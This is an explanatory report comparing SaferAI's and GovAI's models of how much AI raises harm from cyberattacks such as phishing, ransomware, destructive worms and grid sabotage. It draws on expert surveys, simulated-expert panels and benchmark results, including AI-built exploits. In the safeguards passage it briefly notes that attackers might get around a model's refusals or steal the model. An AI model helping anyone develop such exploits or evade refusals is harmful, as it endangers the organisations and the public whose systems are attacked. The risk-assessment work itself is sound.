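| A | 6 | 150 | 3% | $0.7 million | $19 million |
| B | 12 | 220 | 8% | $0.9 million | $190 million |
| C | 30 | 400 | 15% | $1.2 million | $2.16 billion |

The middle result is $190 million, but the average is $790 million, because draw C is much larger than the other two. The same thing happens on a larger scale in SaferAI's simulation. With state-of-the-art AI, the 5th percentile for the ransomware scenario is $9 million a year and the 95th is $1.75 billion. The most common result is about $103 million.

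That last figure is almost identical to the hand-calculated baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't mean that AI adds nothing. The peak of a lopsided curve is usually well below its average, and it also differs from the product of the most likely values. SaferAI measures uplift by dividing the simulated average with AI by the simulated average without it.

The spread describes how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much harm would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those separately. This limitation matters more for an attack on a power grid than for ransomware against small firms, which succeeds more than a hundred times a year in the baseline.

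The calculation also assumes that, for a given level of AI ability, the number of gangs and their chance of success are unrelated. But an attack that began to succeed twice as often would attract more criminals, and victims who kept losing money would improve their defences. Experts could instead estimate the total damage directly and take such reactions into account. However, two experts who gave different totals might be imagining different attacks, and nobody could tell which step they disagreed about. SaferAI's method makes those disagreements visible.

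## SaferAI's results: which attacks gained most from AI, and how firm the order is

SaferAI ran its nine models at both the "state of the art" setting, which represents the AI of 2025, and the "saturated" setting. With the AI of 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and fell below it in two. Murray and colleagues describe only the top and bottom of this order in the text and show the rest in a bar chart. The table lists what they report for each scenario.

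| Scenario | Expected harm with 2025 AI | Chance of success | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Rises most | Rises | One of the two largest increases in the number of attacks |
| Data breach | Rises | No improvement | The other of the two largest increases in attacks |
| Sale of access | Rises | Rises | At least one other factor falls |
| Denial of service | Rises | Rises | At least one other factor falls |
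| Small-business ransomware | Rises | Rises | More gangs |
| Large-business ransomware | Falls | Rises | Hardly any more gangs |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rises | Rises | |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rises | Rises | AI of 2025 gives little help with sophisticated exploits |
| Espionage | Falls | Falls | All four main factors fall |

This order ranks scenarios by uplift rather than added harm, so a scenario with a small baseline could come first and still add few dollars of harm. Converting uplift into added harm requires each scenario's baseline, and the paper gives a full baseline only for small-business ransomware. For that scenario, the hand calculation from the most likely values gives added harm of roughly $150 million a year with 2025 AI and $450 million with saturated AI.

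Phishing may well come first in dollars too. In 2025, American victims reported $3.05 billion in business email compromise losses to the FBI. If amateurs caused a tenth of that, which is only an assumption, AI that doubled the amount they stole would add about $305 million in losses a year.

### Why two scenarios fell

It is odd that better tools should reduce the harm an attacker is expected to cause, since the attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would create extra work and could mislead its users. They made this argument about espionage in general and about the size of the ransom in ransomware attacks on large businesses. They acknowledged that the most capable states could probably limit these problems. But small reductions compound, so a 10% fall in each of the four factors lowers expected harm by 34%.

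Murray and colleagues give a second reason, which has nothing to do with attackers. The simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, even though SaferAI had shown them the baseline's range. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI fits a curve with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. A simulated expert then says that AI would raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 5 to 25. The expert expected more attackers, but the model's average falls by 45%, to 13, because the top of the range has dropped from 100 to 25.

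The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI fails to help spies or gangs that attack large firms. The paper's introduction cites a 2025 espionage campaign that AI orchestrated. The same distortion affects scenarios that rose. In data breaches, sale of access and denial of service, at least one factor fell for these reasons, but others rose enough to outweigh it. SaferAI probably underestimated uplift most where the baseline was most lopsided, which could change the order even if every simulated expert's best guess were right.

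### Which factors and steps account for the change

SaferAI divided the credit for each change among the four factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the sum of all four logarithms.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the most likely values imply that 2025 AI raises the chance of success by 61%, the number of gangs by 20%, damage per success by 12% and attempts per gang by 7.5%. The chance of success accounts for about 56% of the total change, the number of gangs for 22%, damage for 14% and attempts for 9%. SaferAI used averages instead of most likely values, so its own shares may differ.

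No single factor contributed most to the uplift in all nine scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could be unimportant or even negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed most, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. Amateur phishing ranked first, but there was no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the uplift.

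Five ATT&CK tactics, or steps of an attack, contributed most to higher chances of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. The paper's summary lists only execution, impact and initial access. Even these tactics' contributions varied across scenarios, and the contribution of initial access was negative in some.

This list partly reflects how SaferAI built the models. Steps with a very high baseline had little room to show uplift, and the benefit of better research on victims appears under later steps, such as initial access. So the result doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's view that AI saves attackers a lot of work in reconnaissance.

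In SaferAI's analysis of the human panel's answers on small-business ransomware, privilege escalation accounted for most of the increase in the chance of success with 2025 AI, and lateral movement contributed little. With saturated AI, the contributions were more even. A defender who looked only at the 2025 result might neglect the barriers between machines, which become more important once intruders can easily gain higher permissions.

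### AI that solves the hardest tasks

Expected harm rose again when SaferAI modelled saturated AI instead of the AI of 2025. The simulated experts often described narrow bottlenecks that AI had not yet passed. For sabotage of large infrastructure, they consistently said that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. An attack type can therefore rank low for one generation of AI and rise quickly with the next. Espionage was a partial exception because its chance of success stayed about the same.

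The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. In ransomware, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Successful attacks also grew much more against small firms. In sabotage, the number of attackers grew more for large electricity companies than for small ones, especially with saturated AI, but successful attacks on the large companies grew less.

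### Human and simulated experts on the same gang

All nine results come from simulated experts. SaferAI could compare them with people only on small-business ransomware.

The two groups gave similar probabilities. The simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If a simulated estimate is 70% lower, the human one is 3.3 times as large, and because such gaps multiply, two of them make an elevenfold difference. In the full model, the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

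It is unclear which group was closer to the truth. The human average lay above the middle half of the results. SaferAI gave each of the nine experts equal weight, so one or two very pessimistic people could have caused this. Some experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

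The simulated experts made a different kind of mistake, sometimes estimating less uplift from more capable AI even though SaferAI had told them that it could do everything the weaker AI could. For example, their most likely value for the chance that a victim pays was 34% with the AI of 2025 but 30% with saturated AI. They may have focused more on whether a benchmark task resembled the attack than on the AI's overall ability. Human experts avoided this pattern, perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks at once and felt they should give steadily rising answers.

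In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with new panels simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI paper.) The simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap to a question that didn't make clear what the experts should take as given. When they clarified it and ran the panels again, the estimates became consistent. Some of the disagreement between people and language models may therefore come from reading the questions differently.

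They also tested panels of simulated experts on a task with known answers, predicting an AI system's score on a cyber benchmark from other systems' scores. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation with the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. But the true score fell within the panelists' plausible ranges in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, which is further evidence that simulated experts' ranges can be too narrow. Predicting a test score is also much easier to check than predicting how many criminals will join a ransomware group, which is the kind of question SaferAI's panels disagreed on most.

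Two other sources support caution. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that when human experts rated a cybersecurity risk as high, a language model tended to rate it lower. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that nobody had validated simulated experts for this purpose, but they were keen to test them because human experts are scarce and expensive.

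### What the gap could do to the order

The order would stay the same if the simulated experts underestimated uplift by the same factor in every scenario, but it could reverse if the factor varied, as in this invented case.

| Scenario | Uplift from simulated experts | Underestimated by a factor of | Corrected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ×3 | 2 | ×6 |
| B | ×2 | 5 | ×10 |
| C | ×1.2 | 10 | ×12 |

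The scenarios are more likely to be underestimated by different factors than by the same one, because the simulated experts were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on quantities. The underestimate would be larger for a scenario whose uplift came mostly from extra attackers or greater damage. Amateur phishing and data breaches had the largest increases in the number of attacks, so a correction might raise them further. This suggests that phishing's place near the top is firmer than the order of the middle scenarios.

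If the uplift for small-business ransomware were ten times as large, as some of the human results imply, this attack would probably come first unless SaferAI also corrected its estimates for the other eight. Nobody knows how large those corrections should be, because human panels have not estimated those eight.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to prioritise. Such judgements would be reasonable if the errors were similar across scenarios, but the comparison with human experts gives little reason to assume they are. SaferAI's ranking is therefore best treated as a list of hypotheses to test.

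### Limits that affect some scenarios more than others

The phishing result has a particular weakness because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether AI can deceive people. The simulated experts ranked phishing first on the grounds that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. Those reasons are plausible, but they come from general knowledge, not from the benchmark scores that the model's estimates are supposed to be based on.

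Leaving out defenders' reactions also affects some scenarios more than others. A large bank can probably adopt AI defences faster than a small electricity company. If so, the models overstate the harm to banks more than the harm to small infrastructure operators, and attacks on those operators should rank higher than they do.

Sabotage may also rank too low because SaferAI's method handles rare, extreme losses poorly. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. The ranking doesn't include wholly new kinds of attack.

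In the sale-of-access scenario, the criminal finishes work when the stolen login details go on sale, but most of the harm comes later, when someone uses them. SaferAI modelled the theft in detail but the later harm only roughly. It considered only buyers who used the details for ransomware, though fraudsters and spies could buy them too, so its estimate of the harm is probably too low.

### Asking for the total instead

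Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in an online exchange with SaferAI. He expected to get better estimates by showing experts what a new model can do and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning so that others could check it.

He mainly argued that multiplying separate estimates leaves out reactions that could change the answer enormously. His examples included the responses of criminals and victims, government intervention, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software, which might help them or might turn up more flaws than they can fix in time.

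SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. It also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts had improved people's estimates. It acknowledged that these studies were old and might not apply to cyberattacks, and that errors in combining the parts might cancel out the benefit. It also argued that a single total doesn't show which step of an attack to defend or test.

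SaferAI had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a poor reason to prefer such questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and using a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might instead be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to prevent this.

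Roger has the stronger case for ranking attack types, because a ranking needs totals and the reactions he lists differ from one type to another. SaferAI's breakdown is more useful for deciding how to defend against a particular attack. Each method can also be used to check the other. Halstead and Righetti asked people directly about total yearly damage from worms, and SaferAI says it would like to use such estimates to calibrate its own models but has lacked the time and money. A cheap first test would be to ask a panel for the total added harm of each of the nine scenarios and see whether phishing still came near the top.

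### How quickly "state of the art" went out of date

SaferAI based its 2025 setting on a Cybench score of 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score of 12.5% from a system using o3. The Cybench figure is now far too low. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it attempted, each on the first try. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated. Under SaferAI's most cautious rule, which counts untested tasks as failures, the model would still reach the second hardest of the ten Cybench tasks SaferAI selected.

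This makes little difference in the small-business ransomware model, where Cybench determines only lateral movement, encryption, the victim's decision to pay, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. Setting only those factors to their saturated values raises the hand-calculated harm from about $243 million to $261 million a year. Doing the same for only the BountyBench factors, which include the number of gangs and their chance of breaking in, raises it to about $525 million. Nearly all the remaining increase therefore depends on how well AI can find flaws in real software.

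Here too, AI has moved well beyond the 2025 setting. AI World reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real systems by itself, a task close to what BountyBench tests. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, capabilities would have grown about eightfold in the 14 months since SaferAI ran its simulations.

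SaferAI's saturated results are therefore a better guide to the AI of late 2026 than its "state of the art" results. They may still be too low, because the models give the same estimate for AI that can barely complete the hardest selected tasks as for AI that completes them easily. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, and reports that the testing company Irregular released a benchmark in June with more realistic tasks, such as reaching a restricted network. SaferAI says it is adding other indicators to its models, including simulated networks and records of real incidents.

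New indicators require new expert estimates. The human study of one scenario cost SaferAI $10,000 and took eight weeks. Studying all nine scenarios one after another would take more than 16 months. At the February 2026 rate, AI's cyber capabilities would double three times in that period.

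## GovAI's study of computer worms: the case for putting one attack type first

SaferAI left worms out of its nine scenarios, but Halstead and Righetti put these rare attacks ahead of other types. They asked how much more damage worms would do if AI gave many more people the necessary skill, which most attackers now lack.

Halstead and Righetti study data-damaging worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. The worst of these worms depend on what they call an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs on a distant machine, gives at least an administrator's permissions, and affects software on more than 10 million systems.

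### The two worms of 2017

America's National Security Agency (NSA) had such an exploit, EternalBlue, and used it for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. In May, North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. In June, Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data, and it infected roughly 670,000 machines, including many outside Ukraine. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

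Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the most expensive cyberattacks ever. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in costs reported by eight large companies. They also found another $7.3 billion in lost profits among those companies' customers by comparing them with similar firms. The total could be too high because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost business, or too low because it omits governments and all companies in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion.

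The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. The $1 billion figure is an extrapolation from losses at English hospitals, and Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in it. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would be about $4 billion.

Some published figures for older worms are far higher, such as $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004. Halstead and Righetti reject these because nobody published the calculations behind them. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from another worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

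### How much worse they could have been

Both worms did less damage than they could have. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a security researcher triggered by accident after seven hours. Russia designed NotPetya to stay mostly within Ukraine. The table shows four ways of estimating what a worst-case version would have cost.

| Starting point | Assumption | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry without its off switch, and with no repair available | Infections double every 1.2 hours for another 2–13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
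| NotPetya's cost to Ukraine's economy | The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| Computers that NotPetya destroyed in Ukraine | Owners replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's (2019) | A worm infects 250,000–613,000 companies through email | $85–193 billion |

The third estimate contains an arithmetic error, since 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. It also leaves out lost business. The WannaCry estimate is too high. Infections would not keep doubling for so long, because defenders would disconnect their machines and the worm would run out of new ones to infect. Damage would also grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage.

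Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. Newer versions of Windows are harder to infect, and security software is better at detecting a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others. They therefore treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today.

### Who would release one

The researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled a dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Individual hackers launched many of the worms from before 2005, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000. Then email providers began to filter out malicious messages, and Microsoft made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. The only worms in the dataset since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya.

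Halstead and Righetti infer that amateurs stopped because worms became too difficult, not because they lost interest. There may be a million hobbyist hackers in the world, so it seems almost certain that at least one would release a destructive worm if they could. But the 17 historical worms are weaker evidence than they first appear, because only two of the 15 before 2017 damaged data. The others mostly clogged networks, sent spam or hijacked computers, and somebody willing to do that might not be willing to destroy a hospital's records.

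Criminal groups have reasons to avoid using worms. A Ukrainian gang built the Conficker worm in 2008, but it spread so widely and attracted so much attention that the gang never used it for a major attack. Worms have also been a poor way to make money. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000, while North Korea stole up to $1.5 billion in a single targeted attack on a cryptocurrency exchange.

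### Is the exploit really the bottleneck?

Two states released major worms within three months of the Shadow Brokers leak, after eight years without one. Halstead and Righetti see this as a natural experiment. Elite exploits were the scarce ingredient, because the attackers either could not make them or were saving the ones they had for espionage.

Costs also suggest that ordinary professional hackers can't make elite exploits. If they could, the supply would be large and the price would collapse. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost between $100,000 and $1 million to develop. Brokers pay $1–7 million for comparable exploits, whereas the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. A preliminary analysis that Halstead and Righetti ran with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, found about nine elite exploits in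 real attacks from 2020 to 2025, none developed by a low-skilled attacker.

But the rest of the work isn't trivial. Anyone could download EternalBlue after the leak, yet states carried out both major attacks. A state team wrote WannaCry, which may have taken three to 25 person-months to build, and it was still full of errors. Less skilled hackers may have run out of time, since most targets would have installed Microsoft's patch within a few months. One unidentified developer did build a worm, EternalRocks, from the leaked tools, but it carried nothing destructive and the developer soon withdrew it.

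A worm might also spread without an elite exploit, by combining several weaker ones or relying on people to visit an infected website. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that change their own code after release, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, has since described a prototype that uses AI to tailor its attack to each machine, so fixing one flaw would not stop it. Scientific American reports that the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss such worms, and Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that other kinds of worm may call for safeguards at a lower level of AI ability.

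### The attack types that ranked lower

Halstead and Righetti give different reasons for ranking other attacks below data-damaging worms, and some are stronger than others.

Some worms create botnets, networks of hijacked computers that attackers use to send spam or overwhelm websites. The damage from a botnet depends heavily on which websites the attackers choose, whereas a worm that damages data harms the owner of every machine it infects. This is a good reason to expect larger losses from data-damaging worms, at least when an attacker wants widespread damage.

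Physical sabotage ranked lower because it is difficult. The Stuxnet operation reportedly cost $1–2 billion, including spies and replica centrifuges for testing. This difficulty is a reason to expect few attackers, but it doesn't imply that each attack would do little damage. GovAI examined the power grid in a separate study.

Espionage ranks low partly because the ranking counts only economic harm. Halstead and Righetti also argue that espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much broader set of skills, so progress in one skill would help less. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI agents can now work through whole simulated networks by themselves.

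Even if worms shouldn't rank first, AI's ability to develop elite exploits may still be worth testing early. The NSA used the EternalBlue exploit for spying long before anyone put it in a worm, so a test for this skill would give warning of at least two types of attack.

### The model, worked through

The model has five classes of attacker, which correspond to the five levels of operational capacity. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are capable of releasing a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to do so within a year. Capability has two parts, developing the exploit and building the rest of the worm. The product, p, is that class's yearly chance of an attack. The chance of an attack from any class is then:

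P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so their product is the chance that nobody does. Adding the five probabilities would count a year with two attacks twice. Multiplying the chance of at least one attack by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm of the year. Halstead and Righetti count only the first worm because it could inspire imitators or frighten organisations into improving their security.

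The table uses their median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Attacker | Can develop the exploit | Can build the rest | At least one is willing | Yearly chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2, professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3, team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4, less capable state | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
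| OC5, leading state | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of an attack in a year. If the worm caused $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be about $420 million a year, and at $100 billion it would be $4.2 billion. States account for nearly all of this expected loss, because ability is lowest among the people most willing to attack.

The historical record gives a higher rate of about 13% a year, based on two worms since 2009. However, both followed the same leak and came less than seven weeks apart, so it may be fairer to count them as one event, which would halve the rate.

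Halstead and Righetti then suppose that AI reaches "Elite Exploit Uplift", the level at which 25% of OC2 hackers with access to the best AI could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Changing only the 0.1% in the second row to 25% raises that row's result to 1.7% and the total to 5.8%. The increase is modest because most of these hackers still can't build the rest of the worm. If AI also raised their chance of building the rest from 8% to 50%, the total would be about 14%.

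Factors other than the exploit therefore matter too, even by the model's own numbers. Halstead and Righetti think AI that can write elite exploits would probably also be good at the remaining programming, and note that the expected damage depends heavily on whether this is true.

Another simplification probably makes the risk from individuals look too small. In the model, everyone in a class is equally capable, so "25% of hackers can do it" becomes a 25% chance that all of them can. If instead a random 2% of OC2 hackers could do the whole job (25% × 8%), and willingness were spread evenly among them, the chance of an attack from this class would be about 3.7%, not 1.7%. In retrospect, Halstead and Righetti would have preferred to include the number of attackers separately.

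GovAI's own results come from Monte Carlo sampling across wide ranges, not from medians. GovAI estimates that AI at this level adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. This estimate depends heavily on the damage per attack, but GovAI is inconsistent about that figure. It settles on $10–150 billion when discussing modern worms but uses $1–150 billion in the model.

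### The survey

To get other people's estimates, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded.

Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the researchers' own estimates, which might have influenced their answers. They didn't discuss their answers with one another, so this was not a Delphi study. The respondents were experts the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Most of the questions were about an imagined situation, so nobody will be able to check those answers against real outcomes.

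Respondents in the first wave answered direct questions about damage in 2026, both without further progress in AI and with Elite Exploit Uplift. In the second case, they assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The table gives their median answers. The two baseline probabilities are approximations calculated backwards from the reported increases.

| Estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
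|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triples in both groups. Halstead and Righetti describe the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold. Respondents explained that AI would remove the biggest obstacle for a large group of hackers who are less restrained than states, and that inexperienced attackers might cause enormous damage by accident.

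### Direct estimates against the model

The probabilities in the table fit the model's results fairly well. The experts' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm rises by about 29 percentage points, which adds at least $2.9 billion a year in expected damage. The superforecasters' estimate rises by about 10 points, which adds at least $1 billion. Both figures fall within the model's range of $1–10 billion.

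The median expert's estimates of total damage imply that AI would add $52 billion a year, and the median superforecaster's imply $23 billion. Even their baselines, $15 billion and $10 billion, are more than ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti put at around $1 billion a year. They consider these baselines implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

Very small probabilities may explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. If the loss in that case averaged $5 trillion, it would add $5 billion to the expected damage for the year, half of the superforecasters' baseline. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but here the difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars.

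The relative increase is therefore more reliable than any of the dollar figures, but ranking attacks by added harm requires dollar figures. An extra $1–10 billion is only 0.2–2% of GovAI's estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime, though the share would be about 5–10% if the survey's totals were right. So the case for putting worms first depends partly on giving extra weight to sudden disasters, the main thing AI developers' safety policies aim to prevent.

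### Where respondents disagreed

The researchers and respondents broadly agreed that hobbyists and professional hackers would be willing to release a worm and that hobbyists cannot currently develop the exploit. They disagreed most about the attackers in between and about states.

| Chance that at least one is willing | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, team of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
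| OC4, less capable state | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5, leading state | 3% | 35% | 5% |

These differences greatly change the estimated risk. Putting each group's median estimates of capability and willingness into the model by hand, without AI progress, gives a yearly chance of attack of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, compared with the paper's own 4.2%. Most of the experts' figure comes from leading states, while most of the superforecasters' comes from OC3 teams and less capable states. A defender who believed the experts would concentrate on deterring governments, while one who believed the superforecasters would also worry about criminal gangs and terrorists.

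The experts' figures also conflict with the idea of a single bottleneck. Their median estimate was that OC2 hackers had a 0% chance of building the rest of a worm even if someone gave them an elite exploit. Taken literally, this means that AI that helped only with exploits would add no attacks from this group. Yet in the first wave, the median expert thought such AI would more than triple the chance of a $10 billion attack. They may have expected it to help with the other steps, or to help more capable attackers too. The second wave had only four experts, so the conflict may also reflect differences in who answered each wave.

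Experts within each group also disagreed widely. Some gave OC4 states a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%. Halstead and Righetti adjusted their own estimates of exploit capability for OC3 and OC4 attackers towards the survey, so the survey does not independently confirm those estimates.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The first wave also compared the unrestricted release of a model with two other policies. Under one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. Under the other, four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else can download it.

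The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals to work mainly against less skilled attackers, who would be the source of the new danger. More capable groups might get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Respondents also pointed out that a developer can't easily tell an attacker from a legitimate security researcher.

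Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who might have a great many flaws to fix. Halstead and Righetti think that users of popular software install 90% of fixes within about two weeks to three months, and that better AI would raise the risk most during that time. Defenders would gain more after 6–12 months, as software that companies had checked with AI before release replaced older versions. The model leaves out these benefits, so it is more useful for the months after a new ability appears than for the long run.

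### Forecasts that aged quickly

In the summer of 2025, respondents also estimated when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. The report's summary gives the median forecasts as 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives them as 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts "appear conservative", meaning the ability may arrive much sooner.

When respondents answered, AI was already good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits, and this was still true in early 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

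Another of Mythos's exploits met every part of the definition of an elite exploit except reach, because the software it affected runs on far fewer than 10 million systems. Anthropic's experts ran these tests with very large computing budgets, so the results don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months.

Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has reached their threshold, partly because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They cannot easily rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would reach it. The danger they modelled may therefore now depend more on when somebody releases such a model than on when AI gains the ability.

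## GovAI's study of the power grid: a catastrophe judged a poor trigger for safeguards

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe concludes that an extreme attack on the grid, causing $100 billion in damage, is a poor trigger for costly safeguards of its own. That damage is about ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya, and OpenAI uses a similar figure in its safety policy. Many people think of a long blackout when they imagine a catastrophic cyberattack. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), several of seven former officials and security experts pointed to utilities when describing what worried them most about AI-enabled attacks.

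### From a sum of money to a blackout

Van der Merwe estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Once the damage is described as a blackout of a certain size and length, an analyst can ask what an attacker would have to do to cause it.

The link between the two figures is the cost of a day without power for one person. Dividing the damage by the size of the blackout gives the cost that van der Merwe's figures imply:

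$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 per person per day

This is plausible as a rough average. The American economy produces about $240 per person per day, so a blackout that stopped 60% of output would cost about $144 per person per day. The true cost could be lower because people make up some of the lost work later, or higher because of spoiled goods and damaged equipment.

Under other assumptions, a blackout several times smaller than van der Merwe estimated could cost $100 billion. Fortune (2015) described a Lloyd's scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people for about four days, at a cost of $243 billion. That is about $650 per person per day, a figure that includes knock-on effects such as lost trade through closed ports. At that rate, a week-long blackout would reach $100 billion if it affected only 22 million people.

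Van der Merwe estimates that the $100 billion blackout would still be about 10,000 times as large as the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid. For comparison, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine left more than 200,000 people without power for several hours. The table compares cases by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours they were without power. It assumes six hours for Ukraine, and one day and 2.5 people per customer for SaferAI's scenario of sabotage against a large electricity company.

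| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-hours | How many times larger the $100 billion case is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | 6 hours | 1.2 million | 14,000 |
| SaferAI's large-infrastructure scenario | 2.5 million | 1 day | 60 million | 280 |
| $10 billion in damage, at $143 per person per day | 10 million | 7 days | 1.7 billion | 10 |
| $100 billion in damage | 100 million | 7 days | 16.8 billion | 1 |

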